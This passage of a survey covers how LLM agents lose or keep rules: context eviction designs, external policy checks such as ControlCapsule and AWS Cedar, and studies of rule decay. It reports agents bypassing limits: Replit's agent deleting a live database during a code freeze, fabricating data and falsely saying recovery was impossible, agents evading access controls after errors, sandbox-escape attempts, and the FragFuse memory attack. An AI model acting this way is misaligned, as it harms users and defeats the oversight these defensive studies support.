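4. It stops as soon as the context fits. If stripping isn't enough, it removes the episode and starts again with the next one.

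No model decides what to delete, and the user's words stay exactly as typed, so Yue's instruction to wait for her approval would have survived. A rule that the agent found in a policy document is not protected in this way, because the document arrived as tool output. After eviction, only the agent's description of the episode remains. Semenov and Dorofeev criticize Context-Folding for keeping model-written messages that may contain errors, but these descriptions may contain errors too.

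Semenov and Dorofeev tested the design by running all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding and command-line jobs, one after another in a single session with a limit of 80,000 tokens. The agent processed more than 80 million tokens in all. It solved 68.25 per cent of the tasks, averaged over five runs, compared with 68.40 per cent when it began each task in a new session. On three other benchmarks, the two arrangements differed by no more than three points in either direction, which they attribute to chance.

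The result shows that performance need not degrade over a long session. But the tasks were independent, so the agent could discard everything about one task before starting the next and lose nothing. Restarting did equally well on such tasks. The benchmark comparison also left out compaction, the method the design is supposed to replace.

A small case study compared Context Window Lifecycle with compaction. An agent added a function to the Linux kernel and then had to build a second feature on top of it. With Context Window Lifecycle, it still had the details of its first change. With compaction, the summary covered what the function did but omitted the structure the agent needed, so it had to explore the code again. Context Window Lifecycle cost 23 per cent less over three software projects, but the agent using it got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator, and a person had to step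 in. With only one run per project, the study does not establish how often the method helps.

The design has drawbacks. At the 50,000-token limit, tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to reread code that the software had evicted. Each removal also changes earlier text, which prevents the server from reusing its computation. The software also relies on the agent's labels. If the agent marks exploration as action, or fails to declare a dependency, the software will delete something the agent still needs.

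### ContextPipe

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPipe*, borrow from databases, which plan a query, run it within fixed limits and can show an engineer the plan. Their software takes every model call through five phases:

1. Plan estimates how full the window will be and chooses how much to remove.
2. Bind collects messages, memories, tool definitions and other material, and gives each piece a type.
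3. Optimize puts the pieces in order and shortens or removes some of them.
4. Execute checks the finished request against the plan and sends it to the model.
5. Feedback records how many tokens the call used, which improves the next estimate.

Types allow checks that plain text does not. For example, the software can keep each tool result next to the call that produced it, and block any result whose call is missing. It also logs every removal, made or skipped, with the reason. If a rule was missing from the prompt, an engineer can trace which step dropped it.

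The planned amount of removal depends on predicted pressure,

$$P_{\text{pred}} = \frac{T + R}{L}$$

where $T$ is the current input, $R$ is the room reserved for the model's response and $L$ is the input limit. Above 0.60 the software drops tool definitions that the agent is unlikely to use. Above 0.75 it clears old tool results, and from 0.90 it deletes the oldest rounds of conversation. Suppose an agent holds 146,000 tokens, has a limit of 200,000 and usually replies in 6,000. Its current pressure is 0.73, but its predicted pressure is 0.76, so the software clears old results one step before it would otherwise have had to.

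One section of the prompt, called Constraints, stays near the front and is never shortened by the software, so a refund limit stored there is safe. If a supervisor types a limit into the chat, however, the software may delete it with the oldest rounds unless something first copies it into Constraints. Context Window Lifecycle instead protects all the user's messages, although this also keeps small talk.

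Xu and colleagues compared ContextPipe with a harness that only appends text. They used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on three bugs in the web browser qutebrowser, with three runs per bug. The table gives averages per run.

| Measure | Append only | ContextPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 1,045,222 | 730,978 |
| Tokens the server had to process afresh | 46,581 | 99,967 |
| Model calls | 30.2 | 25.0 |
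| Duration | 204 seconds | 188 seconds |

ContextPipe sent 30 per cent fewer tokens, but more than twice as many were new to the server, because each removal changed text that the server would otherwise have reused. If reused tokens cost a fraction $r$ of the full price, the bill in full-price tokens is

$$E(r) = T_{\text{fresh}} + r\,T_{\text{reused}}$$

Selection can raise the cost of input even when it shortens the prompt. ContextPipe and the append-only prompt cost the same when reused input is priced at 14.5 per cent of the full rate ($r = 0.145$). At 10 per cent, close to what DeepSeek charges, ContextPipe's input costs about 11 per cent more. At the 5 per cent OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same token counts would make it about 36 per cent more expensive.

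The test used three of the 79 available bugs, too few to show much about quality, and Xu and colleagues report only an "exploratory quality tie", without success rates. The test also did not involve a nearly full window. In the published record of the most demanding bug, the software began to trim tool definitions at a pressure of 0.20 and to clear results at 0.31. Those values are far below the stated thresholds, so the experiment apparently used stricter settings than the design describes.

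### Choosing before the need is known

Xu and colleagues describe selection as a knapsack problem, in which a packer with limited space wants the most valuable load. In symbols, the harness should choose which pieces to keep so as to

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i \mu_i v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \mu_i t_i \le B$$

where $\mu_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, $t_i$ is its length, $B$ is the budget and $v_i$ is its value. Software can count $t_i$ exactly. But $v_i$ depends on what the agent will have to do later, and Xu and colleagues concede that they cannot precisely quantify it. The refund limit, for example, shows no value until the first large refund.

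Anthropic advises developers who use compaction to test the summarizing prompt on recordings of complex agent runs, first making sure it captures every relevant detail and then cutting the surplus. This should work well for details that agents need regularly. But a developer whose recordings contain no large refund would have no reason to notice that the summaries drop the refund limit.

A better answer from supporters of selection is to delete only what the agent can get back. Clearing, fetching and Context Window Lifecycle all rely on this to some extent. The harness then has to determine whether a piece is recoverable, which is easier than predicting whether it will matter. Semenov and Dorofeev's experiment with a 50,000-token limit supports the idea, since the agent lost code it still needed, found it again and remained as accurate as before.

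Recovery worked there because a programmer, human or AI, who lacks a necessary piece of code soon runs into problems and looks for it. A missing prohibition doesn't cause problems that would prompt a search. If the harness has dropped the refund limit, the agent can send the 800 dollars without getting an error, and it has no reason to look for a rule that is no longer in its context.

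## The case for keeping rules outside the prompt

No error appears when an agent loses its refund limit, but ordinary code can raise one. If the harness checks every refund against a stored limit before paying it, it stops the 800-dollar payment whether or not the limit is still in the model's context. People who hold this third view accept that prompt text influences a model, but they don't think it can guarantee anything, so they want binding rules in a store that the model cannot edit.

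Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the common alternative "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a developer puts a rule in the prompt and relies on the model to obey it. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database although its user had clearly told it to change nothing. She puts the hard limits in OpenClaw's configuration file in the same category. Baracaldo, a security researcher at IBM, accepts that describing rules in a prompt can help the model plan, but she objects when developers count the description as enforcement.

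Her advice depends on how precisely a rule can be defined. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but a rule like "prevent hateful speech" needs a trained model to judge each case, and that model will sometimes be wrong. She considers it a mistake to leave an exact rule, such as a 500-dollar limit, to a model's judgment by stating it only in a prompt. She argues that better training reduces the risk, but that even a well-trained model is a single layer of protection and shouldn't be relied on to check its own behavior.

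### The refund limit as a record

ControlCapsule, a reference design by Santos-Grueiro, stores each rule as a structured record outside the conversation. The supervisor's sentence, "No refund above 500 dollars without my approval," could become this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The supervisor, through her own login |
| Subject (who) | The refund agent |
| Action | Issue a refund |
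| Object | Any order in the shop |
| Effect | Deny |
| Condition | The amount is above 500 dollars and no approval covers it |
| Evidence | An entry in the approval log with the same order number and amount |

The code then blocks a call exactly when

$$\text{action} = \text{refund} \;\wedge\; \text{amount} > 500 \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{approved}(\text{order}, \text{amount})$$

The evidence field stops the agent from taking a customer's word for an approval. A customer can write "your supervisor already agreed to this", and the sentence will enter the model's context, but it won't create an entry in the log. Santos-Grueiro's main design rule is that a text's authority comes from its source, regardless of any claims in the text. Records also use order numbers instead of phrases such as "this order", so that approval for one customer's blender can't carry over to another customer's coffee machine.

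### From the record to a blocked call

At each step of the agent's work, ControlCapsule goes through the following sequence:

1. The software collects every rule that might apply. It doesn't yet know which tool the model will choose, so it takes the rules for all the available ones.
2. It writes those rules into a part of the context that it has reserved for them.
3. It tests whether the complete set fits. If not, it refuses to continue as normal. It can split the task, request more room, ask a person or block outside actions, but it may not shorten a rule.
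4. Only then does it fill the remaining space with messages, documents and tool results, which it may summarize.
5. It logs which rules were in force and which of them reached the prompt.
6. The model proposes a tool call, and the action check looks up the rules for that exact call.

The refund agent's reserve is 5,000 tokens. Forty rules of 110 tokens each take up 4,400 and fit. Ten more would bring the total to 5,500, and the harness would stop instead of dropping a few rules. Pinning alone doesn't give this protection. In Santos-Grueiro's overload test, pinning alone let the run continue with an incomplete set of rules in 25 of 48 cases.

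Suppose a customer asks for 80 dollars back on a kettle, and the model proposes that refund on order 4417. The amount is below the limit and no other rule forbids the payment, so the harness sends it. For the coffee machine, the model proposes a refund of 800 dollars on order 4418. The check finds that the amount is above the 500-dollar limit and that the log has no approval for that order, so it blocks the call and returns an error explaining that the refund needs approval. The agent can then ask the supervisor, and if she approves through her own login, the same call will succeed.

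The record would still allow two refunds of 400 dollars on order 4418, because its condition checks each refund separately. Whoever writes the record must anticipate this and make the condition add up all refunds on the order, which also requires the software to keep a running total.

Santos-Grueiro still wants the rule in the prompt, because the model can then request approval before it promises the customer anything, and because some decisions about a case come before any tool call. But ControlCapsule has no measured advantage over a simpler arrangement that repeats the exact rules at each step, tests that they fit and checks actions separately. A shop with a dozen rules probably needs only the simpler arrangement.

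### How much a check can guarantee

An action check decides from facts that other software gives it, such as the amount, the customer and the state of the approval log. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, separate errors in those facts from errors in the check. Let $c$ be the true facts, $\hat{c}$ the facts that the check receives, and $U$ the event that an unsafe action goes through. Then

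$$\Pr(U) = \Pr(\hat{c} \neq c)\Pr(U \mid \hat{c} \neq c) + \Pr(\hat{c} = c)\Pr(U \mid \hat{c} = c)$$

No probability exceeds 1, so removing one factor from each product can only make the sum larger:

$$\Pr(U) \le \Pr(\hat{c} \neq c) + \Pr(U \mid \hat{c} = c)$$

The chance of allowing an unsafe action is at most the chance that the facts are wrong plus the chance that the check errs on correct facts.

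Suppose, for illustration, that the facts are wrong for 2 per cent of the refund agent's calls, perhaps because the order system sometimes reports the wrong currency, and that the check wrongly allows 0.1 per cent of calls when the facts are right. The bound is then 2.1 per cent, or 210 unsafe actions in 10,000 calls. Perfecting the check would lower it only to 200, while halving the errors in the facts would lower it to 110. This shop should therefore fix its order system before it hires anyone to verify the check mathematically.

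The actual rate may be far below the bound, because a wrong fact often does no harm or makes the check too strict. If only a tenth of the calls with wrong facts led to an unsafe payment, the rate would be

$$0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.00298$$

or about 30 calls in 10,000.

The "algebra" in the title is a method for combining rules from several sources, for example when one agent hands work to another. Leaving out data access, security levels and audit duties, it reads

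$$(T_1, B_1, h_1) \otimes (T_2, B_2, h_2) = (T_1 \cap T_2,\; \min(B_1, B_2),\; h_1 \vee h_2)$$

where $T$ is the set of permitted tools, $B$ the remaining budget and $h$ whether a person must approve. Suppose the refund agent may look up orders, issue refunds and send email, has 20 dollars left for computing, and needs approval. It passes a case to a second agent that may look up orders, issue refunds and change addresses, has 50 dollars, and needs no approval. On this case the second agent may only look up orders and issue refunds, with 20 dollars and with approval. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combination is never looser than either input and never stricter than the two together require. An agent therefore can't escape a limit by delegating the forbidden step, provided the software has the right facts and nothing bypasses it.

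### A test of the policy algebra

Tripathi and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, tested their software on 1,936 agent actions, 842 of which broke at least one policy. They compared it with a simpler check based on the user's role and a list of permitted tools.

| Measure | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on unsafe actions | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
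| Interventions on safe actions | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

An intervention is any decision other than immediate permission. The 798 interventions consist of 619 refusals, 121 requests for human approval and 58 orders to save some usable work before the budget ran out. The simpler check mostly failed when an action passed on every point it examined but broke a rule about something else, such as the type of data or an earlier step in a chain of agents.

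Both systems in this comparison keep their rules outside the prompt, so the test supports detailed checks over crude ones but doesn't measure what an agent would do with written instructions alone. Tripathi and colleagues built the workload themselves and give no uncertainty intervals.

They attribute the 44 misses to wrong facts, such as mislabeled documents and outdated service records, and conclude that the misses don't count against the algebra. This is too generous for some of the misses, such as the harmful notes that got into the agent's memory because a filter matched exact wording rather than meaning. That seems at least as much a weakness of the check as a wrong fact. If every miss can count as a wrong fact, no test result could show that the check itself errs. The check did worst on attempts to break out of the agent's isolated computing environment, where it let through 9 of 43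 unsafe actions.

### Amazon's refund rule

Companies can already buy this kind of check. In March 2026 Amazon Web Services released a feature for general use that intercepts an agent's tool requests and compares them with written policies, according to its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Teams can write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions, or write them in ordinary English and have the software convert them to Cedar. Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway between the agent and its tools, the gateway blocks any tool request that no policy permits.

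Most research systems run the check inside the agent's own process, according to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls actually check. AWS puts it outside both the model and the agent's code, so that a company can audit the rules without having to understand the agent.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a rule much like the coffee machine shop's. Only a user named John may process refunds, and refunds must be "$500 or less". The Cedar version permits a refund when `context.input.amount < 500`, so it denies a refund of exactly $500, which the English rule allows. This error would annoy a few customers and be quick to correct. The opposite error would allow a payment that the written policy forbids, and the check would repeat it every time.

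Amazon's example also refuses larger refunds outright, with no way to approve them. A developer might add an "approved" field to the refund tool, but the model fills in the tool's fields and could enter "yes" without any approval. The check has to read the approval from a source that the model can't write to, such as the supervisor's log.

### Ways around the check

The gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. This limitation is modest for an agent with one tool for moving money but serious for a coding agent that can run commands. If a rule blocks the delete command, the coding agent may write and run a short program that deletes the files.

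*ActPlane* (2026) tested several kinds of check on the same 190 recorded agent runs. Its score covers the whole process, from translating the policy to the agent's recovery after a blocked step. Fixed patterns applied to tool calls, the method in Claude Code and Codex, scored 45.3 per cent. A language model that judged each call scored 48.4 per cent, and a system that tracks how information flows between tools scored 48.9 per cent. The deterministic patterns did no better than the model's judgement, which weakens the case for code. ActPlane places its checks in the operating system, where they can also catch actions a program takes on the agent's behalf.

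Blocking a call may even prompt an agent to look for another way to get the same result. Baracaldo cites *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents harmless errors such as a missing file. In 64.7 per cent of the runs where an agent hit an error, it then did something dangerous, such as scouting systems without authorization or getting around access controls. The experiment didn't test refusals from an action check, but these also reach the agent as errors. That is a good reason to check every route to a forbidden result before relying on one blocked tool.

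### Rules that need judgement

Many of a shop's rules can't be reduced to a number. Applying "be generous with loyal customers" or "refuse refunds when the customer caused the damage" requires interpreting the case. Critics can fairly argue that formal records cover the easy rules and leave the hard ones to the model.

Baracaldo largely accepts this. For rules that nobody can define exactly, she recommends several layers of trained detectors and other imperfect methods. Amazon's product moved the same way in June 2026, when it added support for Guardrails, Amazon's filters for problems such as harmful content, as Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reported. But such filters inherit the weaknesses of the models behind them. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into pieces, mixes them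 with harmless text in the agent's memory and lets the agent reassemble them. It defeated all three dedicated model-based guards it was tested against.

A mixed rule can sometimes be split. A model or a person decides whether the customer broke the machine and records the answer, and code then applies the refund limit to that decision. In terms of the bound, the judgement becomes one of the facts. It can still be wrong, but a mistake about the damage can't also remove the need for approval above 500 dollars.

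Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send email but must alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. The policy algebra always takes the stricter permission, so it would block the alert. Hospitals have long dealt with a similar problem through "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open a chart that is normally off limits. But somebody has to foresee the emergency and write the exception. Baracaldo also considers conflicts between exact and fuzzy rules unsolved.

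### The cost to useful work

A shop would notice that Tripathi and colleagues' software had a task completion rate 3.8 points lower than the simpler check and intervened on twice as many safe actions.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) provides better evidence on whether checks prevent agents from completing tasks. It translated the policies of an airline and a retailer into Datalog, a logic language, and ran customer-service agents with and without enforcement. Both groups had the written policy in their prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the check. In runs where the check refused at least one call, compliance improved and agents still completed their tasks. Many refusals were for problems an agent can fix, such as missing identity verification or consent. An error that names the missing step helps the agent correct the problem, and with a bare refusal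 it might well have failed the task.

The other test had a different workload and compared two kinds of check, so these results don't contradict the losses it found. They suggest that such losses depend largely on how a system handles a refusal.

### Who writes the records

*AC4A* (2026) controls which calendars, bookings and other resources an agent may access, but by design it does not specify what the permissions should be. This is reasonable for a research project, but it leaves most of the work to the customer, who has to write each record, update it when the policy changes and remove it when it expires.

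Even specialists find it difficult to list every rule. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written airline and retail policies into checks on tool calls, then evaluates the result against a separate set of handwritten rules. The handwritten retail set has 11 rules, two of which were missing until an audit of the experiment. An action check can't enforce a rule nobody has entered, and a shop's rules may be scattered across manuals, emails and people's memories.

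Language models could draft the records for people to review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found four research papers that propose this but no production system in its sample that does it. Amazon's conversion from English to Cedar comes close. Reviewing a draft is less work than writing one, but the reviewer would still have to notice the difference between "500 or less" and "less than 500".

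Instructions that people type during a session are harder to handle. A check on deletions would have protected Summer Yue's inbox only if software had first recognized her chat message as a rule and recorded it. A model could try to do this, but it might miss a rule. For email, a built-in rule requiring confirmation before any bulk deletion is safer, because the user's protection then doesn't depend on how she phrases a message.

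## Are rules still followed when they remain in the context?

An instruction that exists only in a chat, like Summer Yue's, works only if the model obeys it. Even when the harness deletes nothing and the context window is half empty, models can break rules that are still there word for word. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the remedy depends on which is right. For example, repeating a rule may help if other text has drawn the model's attention away from it, but not if another rule contradicts it.

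### Why a visible rule might lose its effect

The usual explanation is attention dilution. When a model generates a token, each attention operation gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. As a simplification, suppose a rule has $m$ tokens that each match the current step with score $s_r$, and the context holds $n$ other tokens with score $s_o$. The rule's share of attention is then

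$$\frac{m\,e^{s_r}}{m\,e^{s_r} + n\,e^{s_o}}$$

If a 12-token rule scores 5 points above everything else, it gets about 41 per cent of the attention in a context of 2,600 tokens and 12 per cent in one of 12,600. But raising its score by 1.6 points would restore its share in the longer context, so training could teach a model to compensate. Real models also combine many attention operations, so the formula is a reason to expect some decline but can't be used to predict how much.

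A rule's position may also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in between, but it tested recall of facts, not obedience to rules. For rules, the effect of position seems to vary by model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models complied more with constraints that came later in a prompt, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not.

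A rule can also conflict with other instructions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which two instructions conflicted and one had priority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the priority instruction 20.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 47.0 per cent. Message roles are supposed to settle such conflicts, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that models respond more to signs of authority or expertise in the text than to formal priority.

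The last proposed cause is imitation. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, including those in their own earlier replies. Once an agent has broken a rule against bullet points, its context contains a bulleted reply to copy. The same tendency can help an agent keep following a rule that requires something, because each compliant reply becomes another example to copy.

### Eight formatting rules over 25 turns

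Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether prohibitions fade faster than requirements. The study ran 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, a model helped to debug a web application whose cache had timed out. On the second turn, it read a policy file with eight rules:

- Three requirements: begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with an audit tag, and include an incident number.
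- Five prohibitions: no bullet points, no headers, no code blocks, no first person, and no use of the word "however".

The user then kept asking the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed written account of the incident, and software checked that reply against all eight rules. No conversation went much beyond 35,000 tokens, so the policy always stayed in the context window.

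Gamage ran this script in three versions. One used only the three tools the task needed. Another added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third added 20 definitions of similar length that described only monitoring equipment, to separate the effect of length from that of content.

The table gives compliance without added tools for the four models whose results Gamage recorded rule by rule. Each cell shows the percentages at turns 5, 16 and 25.

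| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Incident number | Audit tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 / 33 / 20 | 100 / 77 / 53 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 / 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 / 27 / 10 | 100 / 100 / 93 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 47 / 40 / 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 / 60 / 63 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 37 / 97 / 100 | 43 / 80 / 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

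Mistral's fall from 73 to 33 per cent is the study's main result. Each figure comes from 30 trials, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 56 to 86 and 19 to 51, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral included the incident number every time, so a supervisor who checked only for required elements like this would not have noticed the fall.

The general claim in the paper's title is harder to defend. Mistral followed the other three prohibitions at least 87 per cent of the time, and Qwen omitted the required audit tag in most trials at every depth. The prohibitions that weakened most, on bullet points and code blocks, forbid things that models habitually put in technical write-ups. The strength of the habit may therefore matter more than whether a rule forbids or requires something. Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by matching easy and hard rules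 of both kinds, but assigned those labels in advance. Mistral followed "No first person", which was labelled hard, at least 97 per cent of the time.

The study's most striking statistic, $p < 10^{-33}$, shows only that Mistral broke prohibitions more often than requirements overall. The evidence that this gap widened as the conversation grew is much weaker ($p = 0.040$).

Gemma 4's compliance barely declined. It broke the bullet-point rule in only two of 363 trials, both with the added tools, so a long conversation doesn't inevitably weaken a rule. Gamage doesn't know why Gemma kept following the rule, but suggests its training, its architecture or how the server handled its prompt as possible causes. For the other eight models, the study recorded only whether at least one rule failed. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from turn 5 onward, so its results can't show a decline.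 GPT-4.1's failure rate rose and fell without a clear trend.

### Dilution or imitation

Gamage favors dilution as the explanation, and some of the evidence is consistent with it. Across about 4,000 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures but the number of turns did not, so distance in turns is an unlikely cause.

The padding results fit a theory based on length less well. Length accounted for 38 per cent of the extra failures that the cloud tools caused in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of them in Llama 3.3 70B. The subject of the added text explained the rest. The attention formula can explain this if cloud tools look relevant to a debugging task and so get a higher $s_o$ than monitoring equipment. In that case, the remedy would be to remove distracting tools, and simply shortening the context might achieve little. Gamage didn't run the padding arm on Mistral, Qwen or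 Nemotron, the models in which the bullet-point rule weakened.

Imitation explains the gap between requirements and prohibitions at least as well as dilution does. The model can copy an incident number from an earlier reply, but nothing stands out in a reply without bullet points. Gamage objects that imitation should have kept compliance with requirements high from turn 5, when Nemotron's was low. But Nemotron's use of the incident number then rose from 37 to 100 per cent as the policy file moved further back in the context. Imitation predicts a rise once the first few compliant replies are in the context, whereas dilution predicts a fall.

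Gamage acknowledges that the study can't separate the two causes and proposes doing so by giving the model a long history in which every earlier reply obeyed the rules. If compliance still fell, the model couldn't be copying its own mistakes.

### From bullet points to refunds

Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal service hostnames", since both forbid something a model would naturally write. Gamage calls the gap between the two kinds of rule "Security-Recall Divergence", but did not test any security rules and names that as the next experiment.

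The decline could be smaller for security rules. Developers train models to protect passwords and to hesitate before destructive actions, but not to avoid bullet points. A model also has to suppress its habit of using bullet points in nearly every reply, whereas an $800 refund is a single, conspicuous decision. However, a model trained to be helpful may be strongly inclined to give an upset customer the money.

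The way the rules reached the model also limits the comparison. The paper describes them as system-prompt instructions, but its method section shows that the model read them from a file with a tool. Tool output normally carries less authority than the system prompt, so the model might follow a rule in the system prompt for longer. The figures apply more directly to an agent that looks up its shop's policy once, at the start of a session.

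### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People also often cite *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models forget instructions in long conversations. The paper reports the experiment that Breunig lists under context clash. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, performance fell by 39 per cent on average when the requirements were spread over several messages.

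Length can't explain this loss, because most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens and the loss appeared with only two messages. Models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance when Laban and colleagues put all the reworded pieces into a single message, so rewording can't explain it either.

The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. On coding and math tasks, they averaged 30.9 points when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Even the correct programs from split conversations were 27 per cent longer than those from complete prompts, probably because they contained leftovers from wrong guesses. Reliability suffered more than ability, as a model's good runs got about 16 per cent worse while the gap between its good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

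The models failed to revise an early guess, which is different from forgetting a rule. The refund agent has had its 500-dollar limit since the first message, so it has nothing to revise. It would face the same problem as the models if it promised a customer 800 dollars and the supervisor introduced the limit afterwards.

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than these averages suggest. The Decoder says the new test compared tasks split across several messages with the same pieces in a single message, and by that measure the original loss was about 36 per cent.

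### How many rules a model can follow

Compliance also depends on how many rules apply at once. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, a model must write a report that includes between 10 and 500 given keywords. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored 5,993 of these reports from 24 model configurations. With ten keywords, every configuration followed at least 92 per cent of the instructions. With 500, the best followed 68.9 per cent and the worst 6.7 per cent.

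*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) puts the limit much lower, with reliable performance ending at five or six constraints in all 15 models it tested. The two findings are compatible because IFScale's figures count each instruction separately, while this study requires a reply to satisfy every constraint. If a model follows each of $k$ rules with probability $p$, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability $p^k$. At 92 per cent per rule, ten rules give

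$$0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$$

A shop with a dozen rules and 95 per cent compliance on each would get full compliance only 54 per cent of the time.

Compliance can fall much further than this when rules interfere with one another, as they often do. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length in 99 per cent of programs when that was the only style rule, but in only 20 per cent when five others applied. Claude 3.5's rate fell from 97 per cent to 2 per cent. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to reply in JSON, a strict data format, which made four other formatting instructions impossible to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also concludes that conflict between instructions is an important reason why compliance falls as their number grows. A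 shop's staff can find and remove such contradictions without waiting for a better model.

Real agent instructions are longer and more varied than lists of keywords. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from agent instructions, found success rates close to zero for every model once the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. The models it tested are now old. Such tests also probably overstate the problem for the refund agent, because each reply in them has to satisfy many constraints at once, while only a few of the shop's forty rules apply to any one refund.

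*Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measures something closer to task difficulty than to fading rules, despite its title. In the study, coding agents built the same web service under increasing restrictions. At the loosest level, the prompt specified only the web framework. Stricter levels also required a four-layer structure, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it. The service had to pass 291 behavioral checks, and separate software checked whether the agent had followed the restrictions.

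Among the more capable combinations of model and agent software, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 points from the loosest level of restrictions to the strictest. GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2 to 48.0 per cent. The average drop was still 28 points when Dente and colleagues stopped penalizing violations, which suggests that ignored restrictions caused little of it. Of the failed runs they analysed from two of the models, about 71 per cent had logic errors, such as database queries that returned the wrong rows, and 1 per cent or fewer failed mainly because of a broken restriction. The agents mostly obeyed the rules but wrote faulty code, so reminding them of the rules would probably not have helped much.

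### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent may have broken a rule that was still in its context. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, which means that nobody may change anything, but the agent deleted his live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*.

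The timing suggests that the code freeze instruction was still in the context. The AI Incident Database records that Lemkin had given it repeatedly. On the day he made the deletion public, he complained that he couldn't stop the agent from "ignoring my code freezes for more than a chat or two". The context window would normally still contain a message that recent. But if "chat" meant a separate session, the next session may have started without the instruction.

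The agent's confession is weak evidence, as it was in Yue's case. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", which put the freeze back in the context. The agent also admitted disregarding a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Those words don't appear in Lemkin's question, which suggests that the agent could read the directive somewhere, but it could also have made them up. It had fabricated data and claimed that recovery was impossible, although The Stack found a database rollback feature in Replit's documentation.

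Nolan (2025) reported that the agent said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. If the empty results did trigger the deletion, then competing information in the context, in this case an unexpected tool result, outweighed a standing constraint. None of these reports shows what text the model received just before it acted, so it is plausible but not established that the rule was still in the context when the agent broke it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists a similar incident, in which an agent told "Do NOT modify any existing code" changed core configuration files and the system would no longer start.

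### Repeating the rules

The obvious remedy is for the harness to repeat important rules every few turns. Gamage recommends doing so before compliance falls to 50 per cent, a point the paper calls the "Safe Turn Depth". Mistral followed the bullet-point rule in 53.3 per cent of trials at turn 10 and 36.7 per cent at turn 13, so a straight line between them crosses 50 per cent at

$$10 + \frac{53.3 - 50}{53.3 - 36.7} \times 3 \approx 10.6 \text{ turns}$$

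The paper oddly uses "safe" for a point at which the model breaks the rule half the time. Mistral already broke it in 27 per cent of trials at turn 5. The paper also claims that repetition restores compliance, but reports no trial of this.

Other experiments offer some support. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance with all requirements back to 90–100 per cent. Laban and colleagues had the user repeat every earlier requirement with each new message. This improved results by 15 to 20 per cent, but models still did worse than when they received all the requirements at once. The benefit was probably smaller because repeating the requirements leaves the model's earlier wrong answers in the context.

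Repeating rules also takes little compute if the harness does it carefully. The refund agent's forty rules take up 4,400 tokens, so adding a new copy every ten cases would use 44,000 tokens by the hundredth case. The harness could instead keep one extra copy and move it to the end each time, which would let the server reuse most of its earlier computation. Or it could repeat only the refund limit whenever a customer asks for money, which would add about a dozen tokens each time.

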